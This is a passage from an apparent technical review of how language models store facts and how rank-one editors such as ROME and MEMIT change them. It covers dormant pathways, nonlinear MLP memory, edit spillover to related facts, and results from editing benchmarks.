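Without this restriction, the trained edit gave answers that were nearly always both truthful and informative. An edit confined to the 16 selected heads did about as well. Many edits confined to 16 random heads did too, including edits to the same sets for which the earlier intervention had failed. Wang and Veitch then tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits worked as well, although none of the five heads had an accurate classifier.

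The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers. For answers the model wrote itself, the heads' original advantage had come from the choice of edit.

ROME's sweep might have the same weakness, because it used one editor throughout, and fine-tuning worked best at quite different layers.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this result to facts. Wang and Veitch restricted b but not a, so the strength of an edit "at one head" could still depend on every head in that layer. Truthfulness is also a general tendency, so an edit that increases it doesn't have to change one subject and leave similar ones alone, and may therefore work in more places. A comparable test for facts would look for the best edit at random layers and tokens, and score it on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects.

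### Edits through dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, propose a way that an edit could work at a layer that isn't involved in recall. A down-projection's output has far fewer dimensions than its input, so many directions in the key don't affect the output. In GPT-2 Small, this is true of at least 2,304 of the key's 3,072 dimensions. The Eiffel Tower's key can still differ from the Colosseum's in those dimensions, and an edit can connect that difference to the output, creating a pathway that the original model didn't use.

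Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x

Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

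We now give the network the input 1 and replace the hidden vector's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component it would have for the input 5. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output rises from 1 to 5. The network behaves as if it had received a 5, although the third unit, which normally determines the output, hasn't changed.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in factual recall. They gave a model a prompt about one subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and replaced the component of an MLP layer's key along one direction with the component from a prompt about another subject, such as the Colosseum. When they found the direction by gradient descent, the model often gave the second subject's city. This no longer happened when they removed the part of the direction that the down-projection ignores.

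Replacing the entire key had a negligible effect too. If this one matrix mapped the Colosseum's key to "Rome", using the whole key should have moved the answer towards Rome. This result is consistent with the earlier finding that restoring a single MLP layer's output recovers almost nothing. It also counts against the idea that any one layer holds the whole fact.

They then compared this kind of intervention with ROME. For each edit to GPT-2 XL, they looked for a vector v such that changing every key x to x − (v·x)v would alter the layer's output in nearly the same way as the edit. In layers 20 to 35, the two interventions raised the new object's probability by very similar amounts, and they also changed the layer's output by very similar amounts overall. When the part of v that the down-projection ignores was removed, the intervention using v achieved less than 0.1% of the possible rise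 in probability.

This would explain why ROME works in layers with weak traces. However, layers 20 to 35 lie above layer 18, where ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL generalized best. The comparison therefore shows that edits can work without a stored fact, but not that edits at layer 18 work this way. It also leaves out paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, which are harder for an edit to get right.

In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences with two names, where the model has to predict the name that appears only once. They replaced an MLP layer's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction in its activations that changed the model's preference between the names. An intervention can therefore succeed even when the layer's weights hold nothing from training.

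Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They point out that even the third unit in the three-unit network fails the test, because its direction, (0, 0, 1), overlaps with directions that the output ignores. Removing that overlap and repeating the replacement gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. An intervention can therefore depend on ignored directions even when it acts on the unit that the network uses. They also consider the evidence from the two-name sentences weak, because the replacements in MLP layers changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases.

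The objection weakens one method of showing that an edit uses a dormant pathway. But using a successful edit to infer where a fact is stored would still require evidence that no such pathway was available.

### Editing grammar as if it were a fact

Rank-one edits can also insert things that few people would call facts about a subject. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edit worked for "the authors" but didn't carry over to "the pilots" in a similar sentence.

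They also searched for individual neurons tied to grammar in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. One neuron responded consistently to the plural words "these" and "those". Switching it off made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which is not a plural word but tends to appear with plural nouns. Switching off such neurons also rarely changed the model's choice, reversing it in at most 5.2% of cases across the grammatical tests.

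Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. For facts, their evidence is that ROME's edits don't extend to equivalent statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still produced the statement that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model's output recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, efficacy was 96% to 100% for the relations they tested, but scores on reversed statements and synonyms were much lower.

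A linear memory would also produce these failures, so they aren't evidence against one. A sentence that begins with Ottawa or Rome uses a different key from one about Canada. "Tooth pain" and "toothache" probably have keys that overlap too little for the edit to carry over, as with the reworded subjects that Yan and colleagues tested. The failures do challenge the description of the memory's contents as knowledge, if knowing something includes recognizing it in other words.

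The grammar edit bears more directly on storage. A model that handles agreement with a general rule needs no separate entry linking "the authors" to "are". ROME can still change the verb for that phrase alone, as though it were replacing such an entry. So an edit that affects only one subject does not prove that the model had stored something separately for that subject.

Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that traces don't justify ROME's choice of where to edit. Hase and colleagues infer that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues instead think that the understanding behind ROME was too narrow because it covered only the MLP weights, and that a fuller account including attention would lead to better edits.

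### A test with known locations

None of these experiments had an independent record of where the model stored a fact. Testing one localization method against another can show only whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing the locations before training. They further trained existing 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, whereas ordinary text could change all the weights.

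Boglioni and colleagues then applied several current unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen information from a trained model. The methods performed well when judged by the models' answers. But they were very imprecise in targeting the weights that had learned the information, and attacks designed to recover it often succeeded. A simple gradient method aimed at the correct weights removed the information more thoroughly and resisted those attacks.

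The experiment concerns deletion rather than rank-one insertion, and ordinary training doesn't assign facts to random sets of weights. But here the researchers knew which weights held the information, and methods could still change what a model said without finding them. The success of the precisely aimed method also limits how far Hase and colleagues' results generalize, since location may matter little for overriding an answer but a great deal for removing the information behind it.

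## The view that storage is nonlinear and spread over many parts

Some researchers accept that MLP layers store facts but doubt that the down-projection is the right unit to study. They think facts are stored in the whole nonlinear layer, often across several consecutive layers, and that this storage works only together with the attention that supplies its input and uses its output. A rank-one edit changes only one matrix. If they are right, the edit can change an answer without showing how the model stored the old one, and it may disturb structure that many facts share.

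### An identity that holds for any MLP layer

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) state part of this view mathematically in *MLPs are Hebbians*. They use "Hebbian" for a memory that adds up outer products, and prove that any MLP layer equals such a memory in its own hidden features, after whitening.

The proof takes only a few lines. Run the layer on a list of inputs x₁, x₂, …, put the resulting keys side by side in K, and put the layer's outputs in V, so that V = WK. With C = KKᵀ,

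VKᵀC⁻¹ = WKKᵀC⁻¹ = W

The left-hand side is Kohonen's least-squares memory for these pairs. Multiplying it by the key of a new input z gives the layer's output for z:

m(z) = the sum, over all listed inputs xᵢ, of m(xᵢ)·s(xᵢ, z)

Here s(xᵢ, z) = k(xᵢ)ᵀC⁻¹k(z), which is the numerator of the whitened overlap p. This requires only that the listed keys span the whole space, so that C has an inverse.

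This is an identity, so it can't show which facts a trained model stored. The "stored" values are the layer's own outputs, as in the derivation of ROME, so almost any long list of inputs would satisfy it.

The identity is still useful because s compares inputs after the nonlinearity. Garcia and colleagues hand-build layers that multiply two random projections of the input entry by entry, much like the gated MLPs in many recent models. Before whitening, the overlap between two inputs in such a layer is on average the square of their dot product. Inputs with a dot product of 0.1 then overlap by only 0.01, which greatly reduces crosstalk.

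The earlier two-dimensional memory had no room for a third fact, but one fits if the vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) first pass through a nonlinear layer. Suppose the layer turns each input (a, b) into the key (a², ab, b²). The keys are then (1, 0, 0), (0.36, 0.48, 0.64) and (0, 0, 1), which are linearly independent. The matrix with rows (1, −2.08, 1) and (0, 0.75, 1) maps them to the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), up to rounding.

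W is still a linear memory in this example, but the number of facts it can hold depends on the up-projection and the nonlinearity, which rank-one editing doesn't change.

### How much crosstalk a memory can tolerate

A language model doesn't need an exact value, only one that makes the right answer more likely than any other. Garcia and colleagues therefore study the margin, which is the output's dot product with the right answer's vector minus its dot product with a wrong answer's vector. For fact i and wrong answer j, with the correct values as the stored ones,

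margin = s(xᵢ, xᵢ)·(vᵢ − vⱼ)·vᵢ + the sum, over every other fact t, of s(xₜ, xᵢ)·(vᵢ − vⱼ)·vₜ

The first term is the signal and the rest is crosstalk. The model answers correctly as long as the margin is positive for every wrong answer, even if the crosstalk is large.

When inputs and values point in random directions, they prove that the smallest margin in their constructed layer is at least 1 − c√(F log F / (md)), where F is the number of facts, m the length of a key, d the length of the running state, and c a constant. The number of facts can therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, md, whereas exact recall of arbitrary values allows at most m facts.

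A linear layer can also have this kind of capacity. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that a linear d-by-d memory can hold nearly d² facts, if each fact has a different answer and the correct answer only has to score higher than the others. So a model that stores more facts than its keys have dimensions could be using either a linear or a nonlinear memory.

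An MLP needs a larger margin inside a transformer than on its own, because its input comes from attention, which mixes in other tokens. Garcia and colleagues tested this by hiding one meaningful token among random filler tokens and asking the model for the value that belongs to it. They trained the attention layer first, froze it, and then inserted separately trained MLPs of different widths, each trained on 2,048 facts. An MLP on its own answered every question correctly once its smallest margin was above zero, but the whole transformer did so only when that margin was clearly above zero. More filler made attention's output noisier, so the MLP needed a larger margin.

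An edit could therefore weaken a fact without changing the answer to a short test prompt. The margin may shrink but stay positive, so the model may fail only when a longer context adds noise.

Attention can also store facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts either in the MLP or in attention's value matrices, and can trade weights in one for weights in the other. Garcia and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. In one test, they trained a transformer around an MLP and then swapped in another MLP with new facts, so attention couldn't rely on facts it had memorized. When they instead measured only accuracy on the original facts, most of their transformers stored two to eight times as many facts with the same number of MLP weights. They think attention had taken over some of the storage.

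Storing facts and learning to look them up can also be separate steps. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) kept a nonlinear MLP memory fixed and trained only attention to query it. The model had to infer a relation from two examples and apply it to a new subject. Training on as few as eight sequences often gave high accuracy.

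### Replacing the whole layer

If the whole MLP layer is the store, replacing it should change facts more cleanly than adjusting its down-projection. Garcia and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer and 16,384 facts about who wrote which book, each phrased 16 ways. They trained an MLP separately to store the facts, using keys with 512 entries, then kept it fixed while the rest of the model learned to use it.

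They then assigned new authors to 2%, 5% or 10% of the books. Their method, MLP swapping, trains a new MLP on the complete revised list and replaces the old one with it, leaving the rest of the transformer unchanged. They compared it with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, after tuning each editor's settings. The table gives the results for 10% of the facts, counting only the model's top answer. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

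| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| ROME | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

ROME wrote most of the new facts but destroyed nearly all the others, while MEMIT preserved the others but wrote almost none of the new ones. When 2% of the facts were changed, AlphaEdit scored 0.924 and MEMIT scored 0.729.

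The experiment shows that a transformer can use an entire MLP as a replaceable store. The experiment is weaker evidence against editing the down-projection, because MLP swapping uses the answers to all 16,384 questions, including the 14,746 that shouldn't change. The other editors calculate a correction from the changed facts, with at most a summary of the remaining keys. No method in the comparison recalculated only the down-projection from the complete set of answers, which would have tested whether the rest of the layer also has to change.

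The crowded-memory view also predicts these failures, because the layer held 32 facts for every entry in a key. Garcia and colleagues repeated the test with a hand-constructed MLP whose keys had 1,024 entries, and the best of the other editors scored 0.847 instead of 0.550. The larger keys probably helped, but the different construction may have too.

It's also unclear how MLP swapping would work in a pretrained model. The test model had no connections that let information bypass attention or the MLP, and its attention value matrices were fixed so that they couldn't store facts. A pretrained model has dozens of MLP layers that all add to one running state and do much besides recalling facts. Training a replacement this way would require a complete list of what a layer stores, and nobody has one for any of these layers.

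Garcia and colleagues fitted new layers to inputs and outputs recorded for individual tokens at a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained model. The new layers followed the predicted scaling. This shows that this kind of storage can work with realistic vectors, but it doesn't show that Qwen's own layer stores facts this way.

### Early MLP layers and later attention

The best evidence on how pretrained models divide the work comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied about 1,200 CounterFact prompts in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. They describe recall in three steps:

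1. Early MLP layers add many properties of the subject to the running state at the last token of its name.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the end of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers uses the relation to extract the right property from the subject's state.

To test the first step, they converted the state at the last subject token into a ranking of words and checked how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero reduced this share by about 88% in GPT-2 XL, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

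For the other two steps, they stopped the last position from attending to parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL added to the last position a vector whose top word was the answer. MLP layers did this in 31.3%.

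Attention does more here than copy a finished answer, because the answer ranked on average only about 1,000th in the subject's own state when attention extracted it. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues also found an attention head whose weights linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, so part of the model's information about a subject seems to be in attention weights that ROME never changes.

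These measurements are approximate. Converting a state into words is unreliable in early layers, and the analysis of heads used the tokens' starting vectors rather than the richer states that heads receive in practice. Setting ten layers to zero also can't show how a fact is divided among them.

This account broadly matches Meng and colleagues' view that MLP layers collect a subject's properties, but it places much of this work in lower layers and attributes some of the storage to attention. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) goes further, describing recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer.

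### The search for a readable lookup

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out how early MLP layers retrieve a fact. They studied the narrow case of how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. For athletes with two-token names, they reduced the process to five MLP layers. The input to these layers is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and a linear classifier predicts the sport from the output with 86% accuracy.

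The model should connect Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with basketball, but not "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". A linear function of the parts of the name can't do this, because its outputs for the two real names would have to add up to the same total as its outputs for the two mixed-up names.

The simplest explanation would be that single neurons detect a first name and surname together and then write everything the model knows about that person. Three experiments counted against it:

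- Cutting the connections between the five layers clearly reduced performance, so they don't work independently in parallel.
- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
- Among neurons that directly affected the predicted sport, the median neuron produced only about 23% of its response to the name combination itself. The rest came from earlier layers.

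The team then considered a two-stage process in which the first layers scramble each name into a code nearly perpendicular to every other code, and later layers look up the code. If so, a classifier should fail to find the sport until the lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly across the layers, though with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The layers did break up much of the additive structure of the names, so a weaker version of the idea could still be right.

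One neuron in layer 5 was easy to interpret, at least for athletes. It responded more strongly to baseball players, and disabling it made the model worse at predicting their sport. But it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

The team thinks it mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. A readable mechanism may still exist, and the study covers only one kind of fact in one model. Each down-projection could also still act as a linear memory, since its keys are already nonlinear functions of the name. But if five layers build up an athlete's sport together, no single matrix holds the whole fact, and a successful edit to one of them would add to a process shared by all five.

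### Edits that distort a shared structure

A model may also store related facts in a shared arrangement rather than as separate entries. Nishi and colleagues studied this by training a two-layer transformer on facts about their 2,048 invented entities, which they arranged in three circular orders. Each fact stated which entity was one to four steps from another in either direction. The model could infer relations that its training data did not state directly, and its internal states for the entities formed a ring.

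They then edited facts with ROME and measured how much the distances between entities changed. If D holds the distance between every pair of entities before the edit and D\* holds the distances afterwards, the distortion is

R = ‖D\* − D‖ / ‖D‖

Edits that corrected facts the model had learned wrongly still reduced its accuracy on other facts by about 22 percentage points on average, and R explained 90.5% of the variation in lost accuracy.

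Other edits replaced a correct answer with a wrong one a chosen number of steps away. The table shows how the edits affected facts from another circular order, which they were meant to leave unchanged.

| Steps from old to new answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Distortion, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Nishi and colleagues call this effect representation shattering. They think the distortion causes the loss of accuracy, since choosing a more distant answer increased both, but they don't claim to have proved it. The crowded-memory view could explain the same pattern. If a more distant answer needs a larger residual, the outputs for all overlapping keys move further, which would change both the distances and the answers.

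The geometry may also affect whether an edit carries over correctly to related facts. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) links this to how a model represents relations. Its models were also trained from scratch on invented data, and it leaves open whether pretrained models contain the same structure.

Nishi and colleagues did test a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose internal states for the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 edits to facts such as which month comes eight months after January, moving each answer by one, two or three months. Larger shifts broke up the ring more and lowered accuracy more on a general reasoning test. However, the edits contradicted the order of the months, so some damage to the ring is unsurprising. The loss of general reasoning is more surprising, but the experiment doesn't show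 that the broken ring caused it.

Later studies of pretrained models also find distortion but don't establish its effects. Cao and colleagues plotted Llama-3-8B's hidden states for 1,000 factual prompts before and after 3,000 edits. The states shifted markedly with AlphaEdit but much less with their own editor, DeltaEdit, which also preserved the model's general abilities better. Cao and colleagues suggest that the smaller shift explains this advantage, though DeltaEdit also reduces interference between edits.

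Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, measured how much an edit changes a model's states along each direction, relative to how much the states normally vary in that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some directions have almost no normal variation, and a single edit often changed the states by more than the usual amount in many directions. Results on edited facts, unrelated facts and inferences from the edits were generally worse when the distortions were larger. Even a tiny change is large by this measure when the normal variation is close to zero, so Ren and colleagues describe these directions as fragile without assuming that they carry meaning.

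Two recent editing methods try to protect the geometry. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) protect the main directions of the MLP's hidden activations, and report better editing and preservation than other methods over up to 10,000 sequential edits. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalize changes more heavily in directions that ordinary keys use more. After 500 sequential edits with long passages of text, their edited models stayed within 1–2% of their original performance on most general tasks, while models edited with other methods collapsed within 100 to 200 edits.

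ManiEdit's penalty for distorting the geometry is ‖ΔC^(1/2)‖², where Δ is the weight change and C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys. MEMIT uses the same quantity to protect old key–value pairs. ManiEdit gets better results, but it also protects the keys of earlier edits and chooses its editing positions differently. Its results therefore don't show that edits need to protect a shared geometry rather than a crowded linear memory.

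## Do edits spill over to similar subjects and other relations?

A rank-one edit changes the matrix's output for any key by the whitened overlap p times the residual, so an edit's side effects are evidence about what the keys encode. If the key at the end of "Space Needle" identifies only the tower, an edit to the tower's city should also affect subjects with similar keys. The edit should disturb the tower's other facts even more, because questions about its architect or height use the same key.

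### What a subject key predicts

For other subjects, the damage should rise with p, so subjects with similar keys should suffer some and a randomly chosen subject hardly any.

The prediction for other relations is stronger. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by" give the same key because they differ only after "Needle", so the edit adds the same vector for both. If the relation comes first, as in "The architect of the Space Needle is", the earlier words can change the key somewhat, but it should stay close to the edited key, k\*.

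Whether the model then gives a wrong answer depends on its later layers, which have to extract different facts from the same vector.

An edit could also affect other subjects indirectly, through attention. If a prompt mentions the Space Needle before a question about the Louvre, the matrix adds the edit's vector at "Needle", and attention can carry that vector to the end of the prompt. The answer about the Louvre could then change even if the two subjects' keys don't overlap.

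### Neighbouring subjects

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test the prediction about similar subjects. For an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, one such prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is". Meng and colleagues chose neighbours that share the edit's original object, here French, but subjects that share an answer don't necessarily have strongly overlapping keys.

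Typical overlaps are so small that one edit to GPT-J moves a random subject's output by less than 1% of the residual, which explains why scores on random facts, such as those in zsRE, show little damage. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that testing related facts chosen in advance can't detect damage to facts whose connection to the edit nobody foresaw.

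ROME's edits lowered the neighbourhood score by only a few points in Meng and colleagues' tests, as expected if the overlaps are small. But neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject, so they can't detect the indirect route through attention.

### Putting the edited statement first

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt, for example "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer is still French. They made one edit at a time in three models, and the table gives the percentage of prompts for which the correct object remained more likely than the edit's new object.

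| Model and editor | Ordinary prompt | Edited statement first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unedited | 75 | 46 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 52 | 21 |
| ROME | 72 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also did worse with the added sentence, perhaps because models tend to repeat words they have just read, but the edited models' scores dropped much more. Adding the sentence lowered the score by 26 points in the unedited GPT-2 XL, 62 points in the ROME-edited model and 45 points in the MEMIT-edited model. For GPT-J, the drops were 20, 46 and 42 points.

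With the added sentence, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the correct object an average probability 8 percentage points higher than that of the false one. After a ROME edit, the false object's average probability was 38 points higher.

Comparing only two objects can also miss changes to other words. In one example, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited GPT-2 Medium to place the Louvre in Rome. After the edit, mentioning the Louvre made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and made related words such as "Vatican" more likely.

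They therefore used KL divergence to measure how far an edit moved the model's probabilities for every possible next word. In GPT-2 XL, adding the sentence multiplied this shift by about 22 for ROME and 31 for MEMIT, but only by 1.3 for constrained fine-tuning. The measure compares the edited and unedited models on the same text, so a general tendency to repeat recent words can't easily explain the result.

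Montesquieu's name is the same with or without the added sentence, so overlap between Montesquieu's key and Darrieux's is unlikely to explain most of the extra damage. But the added sentence brings in the edited subject's key, which makes the matrix return the edit's new value.

### Other relations of the same subject

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces EVOKE, a benchmark that tests the edited subject's other facts, which CounterFact's three main scores don't cover. For an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, EVOKE includes prompts about when Microsoft was founded (same subject, different relation) and who founded Amazon (same relation, different subject). The table gives the percentage of prompts for which GPT-J still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new object.

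| Editor | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| MEND | 33.8 | 53.1 |
| ROME | 6.8 | 79.6 |
| MEMIT | 17.7 | 82.1 |

ROME and MEMIT hardly affected other subjects but damaged most of the edited subject's other facts. ROME edits raised the average probability of the new object from 0.6% to 54.2% for the edited subject's other relations, but only from 0.3% to 2.5% for other subjects. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's score on the subject's other relations fell from 85.6% to 21.8%.

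Using 1,683 facts, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in larger and newer models in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. For instance, an edited model might give the Eiffel Tower's colour as "New York". In Llama-3-8B, the score for the subject's other relations fell from 92.7% to 29.4% with ROME and 17.4% with MEMIT. The score for neighbouring subjects fell only from 87.2% to about 82% with either editor.

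We would expect this lopsided damage if the key encodes only the subject. But editors that don't use such keys can also damage the subject's other relations, as MEND did. MEND also harmed other subjects, so its edits were less selective in general.

The size of the damage depends on how the benchmark chooses its facts. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used each unedited model's own top answer as the one to preserve, so scores started at 100%. ROME lowered them to 48.5% in GPT-J, 41.1% in GPT-2 XL and 53.6% in Llama-2-7B. Top answers start with a higher probability, so an edit has to shift the probabilities further to overturn them.

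An edit to one relation can correctly change others. If it gives someone a new mother, their siblings and aunts may change as well. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the benchmark RippleEdits, which uses a handmade list of the relations that depend on each edited one and counts only the subject's remaining facts as facts to preserve. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) also tests other relations of the same subject, in a benchmark called FINE-KED.

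*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* separates out the facts that depend on the edited one. Across five editors in GPT-J, an average of 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same still changed from right to wrong.

### How attention spreads the damage

Wang and colleagues also looked for the step at which an edited model goes wrong. They recorded the edited model's internal outputs on prompts that began with the edited statement, then copied some of those outputs into the unedited model. The edit itself lowered the correct answer's average probability by 5.3 percentage points. Copying the outputs of six MLP layers near the edit lowered it by up to 4.6 points, and copying the outputs of six later attention layers lowered it by up to 3.7 points.

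The edit did not change the attention heads' parameters, but it changed their input vectors. Wang and colleagues found that some heads in the edited model attended much more to the last token of the edited subject. The larger this increase, the more likely the edit's new object became, with correlations of 0.55 for prompts that began with the edited statement and 0.53 for prompts about the subject's other relations.

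To test whether the shift causes the damage, they ran the edited model with the original attention pattern in ten consecutive layers. This cut the average probability of the wrong object by 54% in one test and 90% in the other.

They then added a penalty to ROME's search for v\* that applies when a head attends to the edited subject more strongly than any head in that layer did before the edit. In GPT-J, the penalty raised the score for the subject's other relations from 11.9% to 27.8%, and the score when the prompt begins with the edited statement from 30.4% to 49.4%. Success on paraphrases fell from 99.6% to 96.4%.

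The penalty changes v\* but not k\* or C, so the overlaps stayed the same while the damage fell. This is consistent with the linear account of the matrix, which predicts only how much of the residual reaches each key. The damage also depends on which v\* the search finds and how attention responds to it. Even with the penalty, the score for other relations remained far below the unedited model's 79.7%.

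### Several new facts under one key

A shared key also causes trouble when an editor writes several new facts about one subject, as the John Smith batches showed. MEMIT's formula shows how bad the conflict can get. Suppose n facts have exactly the same key k and residuals r₁, …, rₙ. With q = kᵀC⁻¹k, the batch update changes the output for k by

Δk = nq / (λ + nq) · (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

The fraction at the front is less than one, so the output moves part of the way towards the average residual. If the residuals are perpendicular and equally long, each fact gets at most half of its own residual in a batch of two, and at most a tenth in a batch of ten.

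CounterFact is a poor test of this problem because it averages only 1.1 facts per subject. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark, S²RKE, that covers 4,503 subjects and averages 4.9 facts for each. In a preliminary test with MEMIT in GPT-J, they kept the total number of edits fixed while raising the number per subject from one to two and then three. Efficacy and generalization fell each time, but the neighbourhood score and the model's general quality as a language model hardly changed, so the conflict was mostly among facts that shared a key.

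Dong and colleagues' method, MEMIT-Merge, avoids the averaging by searching for one value that gives all the new answers. But those answers can be hard to retrieve when a user asks for them in a different form.

### Failure under instructions

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) edited several facts about each subject into models as plain statements, then tested recall with both a statement to complete and a question inside an instruction to answer briefly. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT-Merge's efficacy was 99.2% with the statements but 75.5% with the instructions.

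They explain the failure by comparing two distances:

- The tolerance radius is the amount of random noise that a model can take in the new value and still reliably give the new answer to the original prompt. In Qwen, it averaged 92.9 for a single fact but only 23.3 when one value had to serve several facts.
- The activation deviation is how much the edit's contribution changes when the wording changes. It averaged 26.1, slightly more than the radius for several facts.

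The keys themselves changed little. Their cosine similarity across the different wordings was 0.88 to 0.92, so Liu and colleagues blame the correction by C for turning small differences between keys into large differences in output. The overlap formula makes this clearer. When an edit writes one value for one key k, its contribution at a slightly different key is p times its contribution at k, so

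deviation = |1 − p| · ‖Δk‖

Two keys with a cosine similarity of 0.9 can overlap much less after whitening. Whitening separates the keys for different subjects, but also the keys for different wordings of a question about the same subject.

Replacing C with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, reduced the deviation in Qwen from 26.1 to 17.4, below the radius. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell only from 2.6 to 2.2, still above that model's radius of 1.7. Liu and colleagues therefore also averaged the search for the value over eight phrasings of each fact. Together, the two changes raised efficacy under instructions to 86.7% in Qwen and from 75.1% to 87.3% in Llama.

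They claim that the edit always fails once the deviation exceeds the radius, which is too strong. MEMIT-Merge still answered about three-quarters of the instructed questions correctly when its average deviation was larger than the average radius. The radius also measures tolerance of noise in random directions, whereas the deviation lies along the edit's own contribution and usually weakens it. A model may therefore tolerate much less deviation than random noise.

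Liu and colleagues also argue that C is redundant because keys for different subjects are nearly perpendicular. In Qwen, the keys' average cosine was 0.04, and scores on other facts fell by only about half a point without C. But those facts were unrelated to the edits, so the test can't show whether C protects similar subjects, which are most at risk.

### Editing at the relation instead

If the key determines which other facts an edit damages, using a different key should change which facts are damaged. "Relation Also Knows" tests this with an editor called RETS, which takes its key from the last token of the relation, such as "of" in "Marco Reus is a citizen of". Attention can already have brought information about Reus to that token, so the key can reflect both the subject and the relation.

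Such a key should differ between a subject's citizenship and his wife, but it may be similar for anyone's citizenship. To protect other people, RETS takes keys from several prompts about other subjects, puts them side by side in a matrix Kₛ, and replaces C with

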